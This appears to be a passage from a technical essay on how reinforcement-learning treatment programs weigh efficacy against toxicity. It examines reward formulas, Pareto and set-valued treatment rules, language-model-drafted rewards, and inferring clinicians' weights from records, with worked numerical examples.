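In the weighted form used earlier, a ratio of five to one is w = 1/6. If a larger fraction kills 400 more cancer cells and 100 more healthy ones, the reward falls by 100 points, and the program will choose the smaller fraction. With a ratio of three to one, the reward would rise by 100 points and the program would choose the larger. The ratio is a value judgement, even though both sides of the formula are counted in cells. The formula also treats all healthy cells alike, although losing cells in the spinal cord is much more serious than losing skin cells that grow back.

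Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, score probabilities instead. Their software takes measurements before treatment and about a month into it, then recommends a daily dose for the rest of the course. It estimates *tcp*, the probability that radiation controls the tumour where it is, and *ntcp*, the probability that radiation causes a complication in normal tissue. The reward is

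tcp × (1 − ntcp)

plus a bonus of 1 or 2 points when the estimates pass set thresholds.

The product has no visible weight, but one follows from it. A small rise in tcp changes the product by (1 − ntcp) for each unit, and a small rise in ntcp changes it by −tcp for each unit. The two cancel when

gain in tcp / rise in ntcp = tcp / (1 − ntcp)

At tcp 0.70 and ntcp 0.172 the ratio is 0.70/0.828, or about 0.85. One percentage point of complication risk then costs as much as 0.85 points of tumour control. At other values the price is different:

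| tcp | ntcp | Tumour control needed to offset one point of complication risk | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.32 points | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 points | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.172 | 0.85 points | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.50 points | 0.40 |

So the exchange rate does vary between patients, according to their prognosis. A patient with a poor chance of tumour control gets a high w, whether or not they would accept more complications for a small gain.

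If tumour control and complications are independent once the dose is fixed, the product tcp × (1 − ntcp) is the probability of tumour control without a complication. That outcome scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0, so a patient whose tumour is under control but who has a complication counts no more than a patient whose tumour is still growing.

Few patients would agree that tumour control with a complication is no better than an uncontrolled tumour. If v is the value of control with a complication, on a scale where an uncontrolled tumour is 0 and control without a complication is 1, the reward becomes tcp × (1 − ntcp) + v × tcp × ntcp. At v = 0.5 and the same starting values, a one-point increase in complication risk cancels out a gain of only 0.38 points in tumour control, less than half as much as in the original formula.

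The product never exceeds 1, so for a single decision an extra bonus point for crossing a threshold outweighs any difference in the product. The rate of 0.85 therefore applies only between doses that earn the same bonus.

The exchange rate also depends on how well the software predicts. For lung cancer, Niraula and colleagues report scores of 0.73 for tcp and 0.79 for ntcp on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with wide variation between test samples. If a patient's true ntcp is 0.30 but the software estimates 0.172, the formula gives an exchange rate of 0.85 instead of 1.00. An error in the medical estimate therefore also changes the value judgement, which can't happen with a fixed w.

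Niraula and colleagues motivate the software by noting that doctors rely largely on professional experience, which may lead them to make different decisions for similar patients. A formula removes that variation by applying one team's trade-off to everyone, so its recommendations are consistent but not otherwise objective.

The same trade-off affects their evaluation. They had no independent standard for the best dose, so they graded recommendations against what had happened to each patient. They classed only tumour control without a complication as a positive outcome. When a patient had both control and a complication, they graded any lower dose as good, although it could have failed to control the tumour. By this scheme, the software improved 74% of the bad clinical decisions in lung cancer and 30% in liver cancer. Those percentages would change if tumour control with a complication counted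 as a partial success.

### Why the numbers rest on judgement

Tumour control and nausea have no common unit. One way to avoid this problem is to score a single outcome. The 2009 group did this in its later design for a lung cancer trial, which Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) describe in *Precision Medicine*. The trial randomly assigns each patient one of two first treatments, and later one of two second treatments and a time to start it. The reward is survival time, measured in months, so the formula needs no weight.

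A survival reward still involves a judgement about toxicity, because it counts toxicity only if it shortens life, which is equivalent to setting w = 1. This would matter a good deal in lung cancer, for which Zhao and colleagues describe three second-line drugs that appear to have similar survival but significantly different toxicity. A survival reward would give a program almost no basis for choosing between them, although the difference in toxicity would matter to a patient.

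A reward function can instead leave out the drug's benefit. In *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide*, a study of a heart-rhythm drug, the reward is −10 for the last dose before a patient has to stop the drug and 0 for every other dose. The 10 is arbitrary, because any other negative number would lead to the same policy when all other rewards are 0. Leaving out the benefit matters more. The program can keep the dose or lower it, and a lower dose carries no penalty unless it leads to stopping.

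Combining drugs requires more judgements. Programs like the one in *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation* schedule several drugs at once in a simulated patient. If one drug damages nerves, another the heart and a third the bone marrow, a weighted reward needs a separate weight for each harm relative to tumour shrinkage. If the harms are combined into a single toxicity score, somebody still has to decide how much numbness equals how much heart damage.

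Choosing thresholds adds further conventions to the reward. The givinostat ranges come from published criteria for judging response to treatment, a respectable source, but those criteria were not written to assign relative values to outcomes. De Carlo and colleagues label platelets below 75 as grade 2 and severe, whereas on the adverse-event scale common in cancer trials, life-threatening harm is grade 4. The 2009 reward uses 0.5 as a convenient cut-off in an invented unit, so tumour shrinkage of 0.49 earns nothing and shrinkage of 0.50 earns 5 points.

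The time horizon can change the trade-off between efficacy and toxicity even when the weights stay the same. If a dose adds 10 points for tumour control but causes nerve damage that subtracts 1 point a month, its net score over six months is 4. If the damage is permanent and the patient lives for two years after the dose, the net score over that time is −14. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between reversible and irreversible toxicity potentially enormous but leave it out of their model for simplicity. The lung cancer design can't count survival beyond the end of follow-up.

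Consulting doctors helps, and Zhao and colleagues recommend close collaboration with clinical researchers on the reward. But doctors disagree with each other and, as the preference studies found, with their patients. Copying doctors' decisions also copies their trade-off between efficacy and toxicity. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy*, trained a program to shrink tumours in simulated trials. According to MIT Media Lab's *artificial intelligence model learns from patient data*, its regimens nearly matched those of human experts when there was no penalty on dose, but used much less drug when there was one. Agreement with experts would therefore favour having no penalty, though a given patient might not.

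### Stating the trade-off before the trial

Statisticians who design dose-finding trials face the same problem but handle it more openly. Traditional early cancer trials are designed to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, leaving efficacy for later. Phase I–II designs choose a dose based on both efficacy and toxicity, which requires an explicit trade-off. In 2004, Peter Thall and John Cook published an influential method for setting this trade-off by questioning the physicians who plan the trial.

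The physicians state the lowest response probability they would accept if the drug had no toxicity, and the highest toxicity probability they would accept if every patient responded. Then they name an intermediate pair of response and toxicity probabilities that they consider as desirable as those two cases. A curve through the three points is an efficacy-toxicity *contour*, and all points on it are equally desirable.

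Say the physicians answer 0.40 response with no toxicity, 0.70 toxicity with certain response, and 0.60 response with 0.40 toxicity. The method measures how far a dose is from the ideal of certain response and no toxicity:

distance = [ ((1 − response)/0.60)ᵖ + (toxicity/0.70)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

The 0.60 is 1 minus the first answer. The exponent p sets how strongly the curve bends, and the third answer fixes it at about 1.45, the value that gives all three points a distance of 1. The desirability of a dose is 1 minus its distance. For the three doses in the earlier example, the results are:

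| Dose | Response | Severe toxicity | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.06 |

Only the middle dose is better than the physicians' contour. At their third point, about 0.80 percentage points of response offset one percentage point of toxicity. That rate is close to the 0.85 in the ARCliDS formula, but here it comes from the physicians' answers to a question about patients. Before the trial starts, they can check the contour and change an answer if they consider any pair of response and toxicity probabilities on it better or worse than the others.

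The numbers still rest on the judgement of a few physicians. One contour also covers every patient in the trial, so the method does not by itself accommodate a patient who would refuse severe side effects whatever the benefit. Its advantage is that its questions are about the probabilities of events, which physicians have opinions on, whereas nobody has a considered opinion on whether death should score −60 or −80. A team with a points-based reward could use the same approach by converting its points into probabilities and asking clinicians whether a 20% risk of death is the right limit for a cure.

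Researchers are still developing these designs. Peter F. Thall writes on his personal website that he and his colleagues are using the method from a 2025 paper on "precision" phase I–II designs to plan a trial of a new targeted drug for advanced breast cancer.

Regulators have also moved away from favouring the highest tolerable dose. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on dosage in oncology recommends that drug companies compare several dosages, preferably in a randomised trial, and consider activity, safety and tolerability together. The guidance sets no numerical weights for efficacy and toxicity, so companies and reviewers still have to decide how much extra toxicity is acceptable for a given increase in response.

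### When a language model writes the reward

*medR*, published by Xu, Habib and colleagues in February 2026, uses a language model to help design rewards for treatment problems such as sepsis. This saves work, since a language model can suggest relevant measurements and write a formula for a new disease in minutes. But it can't find the correct weights between efficacy and toxicity in the medical literature, because the literature doesn't contain them.

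A team that asks a language model for a reward which "improves survival and avoids unnecessary treatment" has already made part of the judgement, by choosing those outcomes and leaving out others, such as disability after discharge. If the instructions don't include weights, the model has to supply them, most likely from the published rewards and guidelines in its training text. It may then repeat familiar numbers and cut-offs, with a fluent explanation that makes them look better founded than they are.

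Someone still has to choose λ, the multiplier that sets the penalty for intensive treatment in the *medR* reward. If the benefit term is the fall in the estimated risk of death and treatment intensity runs from 0 to 1, then at λ = 0.3 a rise of 0.5 in intensity cancels a fall of 15 percentage points in that risk. At λ = 0.1 it cancels a fall of 5 points. A clinician can judge these trade-offs without reading any code, whether a person or a program wrote the formula.

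Choosing between candidate rewards can also involve a value judgement. Suppose a language model drafts ten rewards and the team keeps the one whose policy has the highest estimated survival. Survival is then the real objective, and a draft with a heavy toxicity penalty will tend to be rejected, however reasonable it is. If the team instead keeps the reward whose policy agrees best with past treatment, it adopts the past doctors' trade-off. In effect, the people who write the selection test set the weights, even if they never write down a value for w.

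## Can the choice of weights be left until the patient is seen?

The weights in a hand-set reward have to be chosen before the program can start learning. If a patient has different priorities, someone has to choose new weights and retrain the program. Several research groups avoid this by working out the best treatment for every possible weight in one analysis, so that doctor and patient can settle the trade-off after seeing the results.

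### One calculation for all weights

Normally a patient states a weight and the program returns a treatment. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) instead reports, for each treatment, the range of weights for which it is the best choice. The patient then only has to say which range their weight falls in. If it is near a boundary, they would do about equally well on either treatment, so they can choose by dosing schedule or price.

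For a single decision, the calculation is the same as in the three-dose example. Each dose's reward is a straight line in w, and the best dose is the one whose line is highest at the given w.

Earlier decisions are harder, because the value of today's treatment includes the best treatment tomorrow, which also depends on w:

Qₜ(s, a, w) = rₜ(s, a, w) + E[ max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′, w) ]

Here E is the average over the states the patient might be in next. Suppose the first month's drug leaves half the patients with healthy kidneys and half with kidneys that clear it slowly. In month two, the best dose for healthy kidneys changes at weights of 0.43 and 0.71, as in that example. For slow kidneys, with the higher toxicity given earlier, it changes at 0.60 and 0.75. The average value over both groups is a chain of straight segments with bends at all four weights. The program needs to compute it only at the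 bends and at 0 and 1, since the values in between lie on straight lines. It repeats this for the other first-month drugs, finds the highest chain in each interval, and moves back another month.

This gives exact boundaries, whereas trying w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on could miss a treatment that is best only between two of those values. The number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, though in practice it may stay manageable. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, a poster by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy on an earlier version of the method, reports about 3,000 bends for 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decision points, against a theoretical maximum of about 15 million. The calculation took less than seven seconds.

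The poster also suggests a way to explain the result. A doctor could recommend one treatment to patients who would trade up to seven points of symptom relief for one point of better functioning. Most people would find that easier to judge than a weight of 0.875.

### Schizophrenia drugs and weight gain

Lizotte and colleagues tried the method on data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trial assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs. Patients who stopped the first drug could get a second, again at random, from a set that depended on whether the first had failed to control symptoms or caused unacceptable side effects.

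Many antipsychotics cause weight gain, so the two outcomes were a symptom score and body mass index (BMI) at the end of the patient's time in the trial. The analysis converted both to percentiles, so at w = 0.5 one percentile of symptom relief counts as much as one percentile of BMI. A higher w favours symptom relief.

| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only BMI counts | Never best |
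|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (analysed as one option) | None |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms were milder | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

For patients whose symptoms had been poorly controlled, clozapine was best at every weight except those that gave BMI a strong priority. But doctors keep clozapine as a last resort because it is much more toxic than the other drugs, and weight gain is the only harm included in this reward. The analysis leaves the weights open but fixes the list of outcomes, so a patient who fears clozapine's other harms can't express that by changing w.

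Adding an outcome can also return drugs to consideration. When Lizotte and colleagues included quality of life as a third outcome, every first drug was best for some patients at some weights, even perphenazine and quetiapine, which the two-outcome analysis had ruled out.

The range of weights over which each drug is best also depends on the units of the rewards. When the BMI reward was multiplied by 50 in one test, the three drugs for patients who had switched because of side effects stayed in the same order, but two of them were best only when nearly all the weight was on symptoms. A patient who set a slider to the middle to mean "both matter" would get ziprasidone without knowing that one percentile of BMI counted as much as 50 percentiles of symptoms.

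Lizotte and colleagues acknowledge that they give no margin of error for any of the boundaries and do not correct for bias from missing data. These limitations are important because a patient at w = 0.5 would get the wrong advice if a boundary reported at 0.6 were really at 0.4.

The method also assumes that a patient's priorities form a weighted sum and that the weights stay constant during treatment. The same w appears on both sides of the equation above, so the value of the first drug depends on the patient using the same weights to choose the second. Lizotte and Laber (2016) object in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* that constant weights are unrealistic when experience of a treatment changes a patient's priorities.

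### A dose that no weight selects

The assumption of a weighted sum causes trouble even with one decision. Change the middle dose in the earlier example so that it gives a response probability of 0.38 instead of 0.50, and leave everything else alone:

| Dose | Response | Severe toxicity | Reward | At w = 0.4 | At w = 0.57 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35w − 0.05 | **0.090** | **0.150** | 0.195 |
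| Middle | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.58w − 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05w − 0.45 | −0.030 | 0.149 | **0.285** |

The middle dose beats the low one only when w is above 0.65 and the high one only when w is below 0.53, so no weight makes it the best of the three. Yet neither of the other doses is better on both outcomes, since the low dose has a lower response and the high dose is more toxic. The middle dose is therefore on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one outcome without losing on another, and a weighted sum can miss parts of that front.

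There is an argument for dropping the middle dose anyway. If a hospital gave 37.5% of its patients the high dose and the rest the low dose, average toxicity would be 0.20, the same as with the middle dose, but average response would be 0.41 instead of 0.38. Likewise, a patient who trades off the probabilities of response and toxicity at a fixed rate should prefer a lottery between the low and high doses to the middle dose.

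But a patient may not trade benefit against harm at a fixed rate. Someone with w = 0.7 might refuse any treatment with more than a 25% chance of severe toxicity. That rules out the high dose, and the middle dose then scores better than the low one. The objection is stronger when the outcomes are degrees of benefit and harm, because going from moderate to severe nausea may be worse than going from none to moderate. Lizotte and Laber give an example with three treatments that score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4.9, 4.9) on two outcomes, where higher is better. No weighted sum selects the third treatment, but it would win by 24 to 9 if a patient's satisfaction were the product of the two scores.

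The same thing happened with the CATIE data. For a large share of patients, the weighted-sum method left only olanzapine, which did well on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did well on BMI. It kept an average of 2.26 of the five possible first drugs per patient. Lizotte and Laber then kept every drug on the Pareto front and let preferences change between phases, which raised the average to 4.14.

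They argue that, of two acceptable methods, the one that leaves more choice is better. This is debatable, because a doctor who is given a list of four drugs out of five learns little beyond which one to avoid, and for 32% of patients the new method ruled out nothing.

### Short lists

The Pareto front is also a crude filter. It would keep a dose with response 0.61 and toxicity 0.80 alongside the high dose, because its response is one percentage point higher. It also excludes a treatment that is slightly worse on both outcomes, though a patient might need that treatment because of an allergy to the better one.

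*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2014) bases its treatment rules on clinically meaningful differences. For each outcome, clinicians state the smallest improvement that would justify changing a patient's treatment if everything else stayed the same. With two treatments, a rule recommends one alone if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and isn't worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it returns both. A dynamic treatment regime made of such rules is *set-valued* because each rule returns a set of treatments.

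With a threshold of 0.10 for both response and toxicity, the rule would compare a new dose with an old one like this:

| Extra response | Extra toxicity | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | New dose only |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | Both doses |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | Both doses |

The patient in the middle row faces a real conflict, while the doses in the bottom row hardly differ. The list has to include the estimated outcomes so that the doctor can tell which case applies. The doctor then makes the choice and can consider the patient's wishes, the cost and what the local pharmacy has in stock.

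Nobody using the method has to specify how much toxicity a response is worth, but its thresholds still contain a value judgement. If the toxicity threshold were 0.20, the rule would return only the new dose in the middle row. The differences in that row are the same as those between the low and middle doses in the original three-dose example, where a patient with w = 0.3 does best on the low dose. The list would therefore omit the best dose for that patient.

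Thresholds can also give inconsistent results with three or more treatments. Lizotte and Laber give an example with a threshold of 0.5 and three treatments scoring (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). The first treatment rules out the second, and the second rules out the third, but the first does not rule out the third. If only the first and third are on offer, both stay on the list. Adding the second removes the third, which shortens the list from two treatments to one. To prevent this, they let one treatment exclude another only if it is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the threshold on one. They use the original rule only to attach warnings.

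When there are two decisions, the value of the first treatment depends on a later choice that has not yet been made. Laber and colleagues keep a first treatment if at least one plausible rule for the second decision would justify it. Lizotte and Laber show how much the result depends on which rules count as plausible. For CATIE patients who had stopped a drug because of side effects, there were more than 10¹²⁴ ways to assign second drugs from the lists, but Lizotte and Laber considered only the 1,213 that a linear formula could produce. Using thresholds and leaving out drugs with warnings, they kept an average of 4.30 first drugs. The average fell to 2.56 in a stricter version, which kept a drug only if it was justified under every later choice from the lists.

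Laber and colleagues simulated patients with different preferences to compare set-valued rules, which can offer a list of treatments, with single recommendations based on one weight for everybody. When only 10% of patients faced a real conflict between outcomes, the fixed weights did well unless they were badly wrong. When 45% or 80% did, a slightly wrong weight could give results nearly as bad as those of a doctor who always picked the worst treatment on the list. The set-valued rule's results varied less across patients' preferences.

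Those results assume that the doctor picks the better treatment from the list 75% of the time. Laber and colleagues chose that figure because they believe it reflects clinicians' skill, but they didn't measure that skill. In the setting with 80% conflict, the rule returns both treatments to 90% of patients, so nearly all the benefit comes from the doctor's assumed skill. The lists are more useful when one treatment is usually better. In the setting with 10% conflict, a doctor who always chose the worst treatment on the list did better than one who chose correctly 75% of the time without it.

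Intensive care involves many more decisions, and someone has to act on each one. In *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018) applied these ideas to hourly decisions about blood tests. They estimated four separate values for each decision, covering worsening organ failure, treatment soon after the test, new information and cost. To get a yes or no for every hour, they recommended a test only if testing scored at least as well as not testing on all four values, with some tolerance on cost. The separate values left the trade-off open, so the researchers used past practice to set it, tuning the tolerance until the number of recommended tests roughly matched the number clinicians had ordered.

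### Antibiotics and other people's interests

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, study antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Doctors have to prescribe at once, while laboratory results take days. The laboratory tests the bacteria against several antibiotics, so the records show which drugs would have worked, including those the patient never took. This avoids the usual gap in medical records, at least for a single decision. The reward is

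ω × effectiveness + (1 − ω) × avoidance of second-line drugs

Effectiveness is 1 if the drug works against the infection and 0 otherwise. Avoidance is 1 for a first-line drug and 0 for a second-line one. Second-line drugs act against a broader range of bacteria, but overusing them makes resistance more common in the population.

The formula selects a second-line drug when its extra chance of working exceeds (1 − ω)/ω. The drug has to be at least 11 percentage points more likely to work at ω = 0.9, and at least 25 points at ω = 0.8. At ω = 0.5 the formula would never select it.

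Boominathan and colleagues learn a policy for each of a range of values of ω, and the practitioner picks one when treating the patient. They report that all three of their learning methods found policies that treated patients more effectively than clinicians did and used fewer second-line drugs. Because these policies are better on both outcomes, preferring them to the clinicians' decisions requires no agreement about ω. A value judgement is needed only to choose among these policies, because improving one outcome then worsens the other.

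It is less clear that the patient should choose ω. If a first-line drug fails, the patient has a longer infection, while most of the benefit of avoiding resistance goes to other people. A patient who thought only of this infection would choose ω = 1, and a doctor who thought only of this patient might do the same. If everyone did that, second-line drugs would gradually stop working. A hospital or public health body is better placed to set the penalty for using a second-line drug and apply it equally to everyone.

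Patients could still differ in how much a failed treatment would hurt them. A failed antibiotic is a nuisance for a healthy 25-year-old but may be dangerous for someone with one kidney, and the formula gives both failures the same value. One could multiply effectiveness by how severe a failure would be for the patient, and keep the penalty for second-line drugs the same for all patients. This would separate the patient's interests from everyone else's.

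### Survival and length of stay in intensive care

Newer programs use neural networks that take the weights as an input. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compares three of them with three conventional programs on intensive-care records. The two objectives are mortality and length of stay. Toxicity isn't included, so the results are of little help in weighing a treatment's benefit against its harm. Length of stay is partly a matter of hospital resources, so it is again unclear whose priorities its weight reflects.

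Bansal and Sharma trained the conventional programs once, with equal weights, and scored every program at eleven weights from 0 to 1. They favour a transformer (the kind of network used in language models) that predicts treatments from the patient's history and the requested weights.

They used two methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from treatment that other people chose. Importance sampling gives more influence to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the program would have done. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the program's Q-function from the records. In the table, a higher score is better, and the brackets give the full width of the confidence interval:

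| Weight on mortality | Importance sampling: transformer | Importance sampling: best conventional program | Fitted Q-evaluation: transformer | Fitted Q-evaluation: best conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.904 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 (0.149) | 0.883 | 0.612 | 0.587 |
| 0.4 | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.883 | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.883 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
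| 0.6 | 0.912 (0.269) | 0.883 | 0.572 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 (0.532) | 0.883 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 | 0.529 | 0.574 |

Importance sampling estimates put the transformer ahead of the best conventional program at six of the eleven weights, and never by more than 0.03. At weights of 0.6 and above, which matter most to anyone who cares mainly about survival, its confidence interval is at least nine times as wide as its lead, so the data can't show which program is better.

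Under fitted Q-evaluation, the transformer leads by 0.001 to 0.049 when the weight on mortality is between 0.1 and 0.7. At 0.8 and above, a conventional program leads, even though it was trained with only half the weight on mortality. The intervals for this measure are very narrow, about 0.002, but they are very unlikely to include all the error. When all the weight is on mortality, a program that imitates clinicians scores 0.529 on this measure, the same as the transformer, but under importance sampling it scores 0.045 and the transformer scores 0.913.

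The constant score of 0.883 for the one conventional program is also odd. The program follows the same policy whatever the weight, but its score should change as the weight moves from length of stay to mortality, unless it does equally well on both. Its score under fitted Q-evaluation does change, from 0.590 to 0.502, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Bansal and Sharma conclude that multi-objective programs, the transformer in particular, can learn a diverse range of policies along the Pareto front and let clinicians adjust the trade-off without retraining. Clinicians can enter new weights, but the results combine mortality and length of stay into one score at each weight, so they don't show that the policies differ in the intended way. A program whose policy stayed the same whatever the weights could also score well. A better test would report the two outcomes separately and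 check whether estimated mortality falls as its weight rises, and how much longer patients stay as a result.

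## Can the trade-off be inferred from clinicians' decisions and judgements?

A program with adjustable weights is of little help to patients who don't know which weights they want. But hospital records contain thousands of decisions in which doctors weighed benefit against harm. Several research groups try to infer the weights from those decisions or from clinicians' judgements of finished treatment courses.

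### Working backward from decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed decisions, assuming the decisions were roughly optimal for that function. The analyst supplies the recorded measurements and treatments and a list of outcomes the doctors might care about, and the method estimates a weight for each outcome.

If the reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the totals it produces, such as total tumour volume and total side effects. A common algorithm therefore starts by adding up these totals in the doctors' records. It then picks random weights, finds the best policy for them, estimates that policy's totals, and changes the weights to favour whatever the doctors achieved more of. It repeats the search with the new weights until the policy's totals nearly match the doctors'.

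Several sets of weights can pass this test. In the earlier three-dose example, a doctor who gives every patient with healthy kidneys the middle dose could have any w from 0.43 to 0.71. Her doses for patients who clear the drug slowly narrow the range. The best dose for these patients changes at w = 0.60 and w = 0.75, so her w is between 0.43 and 0.60 if she gives them the low dose, and between 0.60 and 0.71 if she gives them the middle dose.

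Records from more patients don't remove every ambiguity in the inferred reward. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding a potential-based shaping term. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any records. Researchers therefore restrict the form of the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of a few named outcomes, but the inferred reward is then unique only within that form.

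Decisions also depend on how likely doctors think each outcome is. A doctor who gives the low dose to a patient with healthy kidneys may have w = 0.3, or she may have w = 0.5 and wrongly expect as much toxicity as in a patient who clears the drug slowly. An analyst who uses the correct probabilities will infer a w below 0.43 in both cases.

### Tumour size and side effects

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a doctor's reward in terms of what would happen under each possible treatment:

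reward = w₁ × predicted tumour volume + w₂ × predicted side effects

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each. If w₁ is larger in magnitude, the doctor treats aggressively. The predictions come from a neural network trained on the records, with an adjustment for doctors choosing treatments based on each patient's history. The predictions rely on the usual assumptions about records, including that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices.

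To test the method, the team simulated 10,000 treatment courses by a cautious doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, the method recovered these weights more accurately than the alternatives. A version that used only the patient's current measurements failed because the doctor's decisions depended on the patient's history. The policy learned from the recovered reward matched 81.8% of the doctor's decisions, compared with 77.8% for the next best method.

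This simulated doctor maximised a weighted sum of those two outcomes, so the experiment shows that the method can find such weights when they exist. A real doctor may not make decisions that way.

Bica and colleagues also studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who received antibiotics. They inferred the largest weight for lowering temperature and the second largest for the white blood cell count. They consider this consistent with guidelines, because fever and a high white count are warning signs of sepsis. But doctors may start antibiotics because of a fever and stop when it goes, without aiming to lower the temperature. If that were the aim, paracetamol would often be enough. The two weights also don't measure how much harm from antibiotics the doctors would accept.

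The team claims only that the weights describe how doctors effectively behave, not how they think. It proposes using the weights to audit treatment and find variation in practice. For example, a hospital could learn that one ward treats similar patients more aggressively than another, and then ask why.

*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) uses an additive model instead, which fits a separate curve to each predicted outcome. A curve can represent a target range, such as blood sugar that should be neither high nor low, which a single weight can't. The paper also gives a reason to infer doctors' goals rather than simply imitate their decisions: imitated rules don't transfer well when the available treatments change. An analyst who knows w can apply it to the response and toxicity of a drug that no doctor in the records prescribed.

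### Weights that depend on the patient

In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) allow the weights on outcomes to differ between patients. They assume that clinicians try to choose the best treatment according to each patient's own priorities and sometimes fail. Their method covers a single decision between two treatments, with two outcomes.

The method first estimates both outcomes under each treatment from the patient's characteristics. Then, for each candidate weight, it works out which treatment would be better for each patient and compares that with the clinician's choice. If a weight of 0.3 agrees with the clinicians' choices for 60 of 100 patients and a weight of 0.7 agrees for 80, the method selects 0.7 and estimates that clinicians choose the best treatment 80% of the time. In the full version, both the weight and the clinicians' success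 rate depend on patient characteristics such as age.

In simulations, estimates of the weight were less accurate and more variable when clinicians made more mistakes. With a true weight of 0.75, 100 patients and clinicians who were right 80% of the time, the average estimate was 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When clinicians were right only 60% of the time, the average was 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.24. Patient-specific weights were even harder to estimate. Increasing the number of patients from 100 to 500 reduced the typical error in the formula for the weights only from 2.42 to 1.68, which is still large compared with the true coefficients of 1 and −0.5. Even so, only 15% of treatment recommendations were wrong with 100 patients and 8% with 500, because quite different weights often lead to the same treatment.

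The method's application to bipolar disorder shows the same problem in real data. Antidepressants can relieve depression but may set off mania or cause other side effects. Luckett and colleagues used observational records to infer how clinicians weigh these outcomes. When the outcomes were depression and a side-effect score, three versions of the model gave these results, with lower scores better:

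| Version of the model | Weight on depression | Depression score | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight and same clinician success rate for all patients | 0.798 | 2.341 | 0.153 |
| Same weight, success rate varies | 0.034 | 2.393 | 0.150 |
| Both vary | 0.239 (average) | 2.400 | 0.154 |
| Usual care | – | 2.481 | 0.172 |

In the first version, one point of depression counts about four times as much as one point of side effects. In the second, a point of side effects counts 28 times as much as a point of depression. Yet the estimated outcomes are nearly the same. These records may support a treatment rule, but they aren't enough to determine what relief from depression is worth.

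In the other analysis, of depression against mania, the model estimated that clinicians chose the best treatment for only about 40% of patients, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This undermines the premise that clinicians roughly follow their patients' priorities. It also shows that the method can select a weight that clinicians mostly acted against. If the success rate is the same for all patients, a weight that agrees with 40% of the choices fits as well as one that agrees with 60%, and better than one that agrees with 55%.

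The same analysis rejected the hypothesis that all patients have the same preferences (p < 0.001). In the fitted formula, the weight on depression is above 0.99 for patients with a history of substance abuse and below 0.2 for everyone else. But patients with that history who took antidepressants had worse depression and mania than those who didn't. If the drugs caused both, avoiding them would be best at every weight, and the trade-off could not be inferred from clinicians' choices for this group.

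### Comparisons in place of points

Clinicians may find it easier to say which of two treatment courses went better than to score either one. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) motivate the method in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* by noting that numerical feedback is often unavailable, or that designers make it up to suit the algorithm. The −60 for death in the 2009 cancer simulation is an example of a made-up reward.

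One common way to turn comparisons into a reward is to assume that

probability of preferring course A to course B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the total reward of a course. If clinicians prefer A 80% of the time, A's total must be higher by 1.39, and if they prefer it 90% of the time, by 2.20. The learner searches for a reward function whose totals reproduce all the comparisons. Because clinicians can rank a poor course below a good one, the resulting policy can improve on the treatment in the records, whereas imitation copies the mistakes too.

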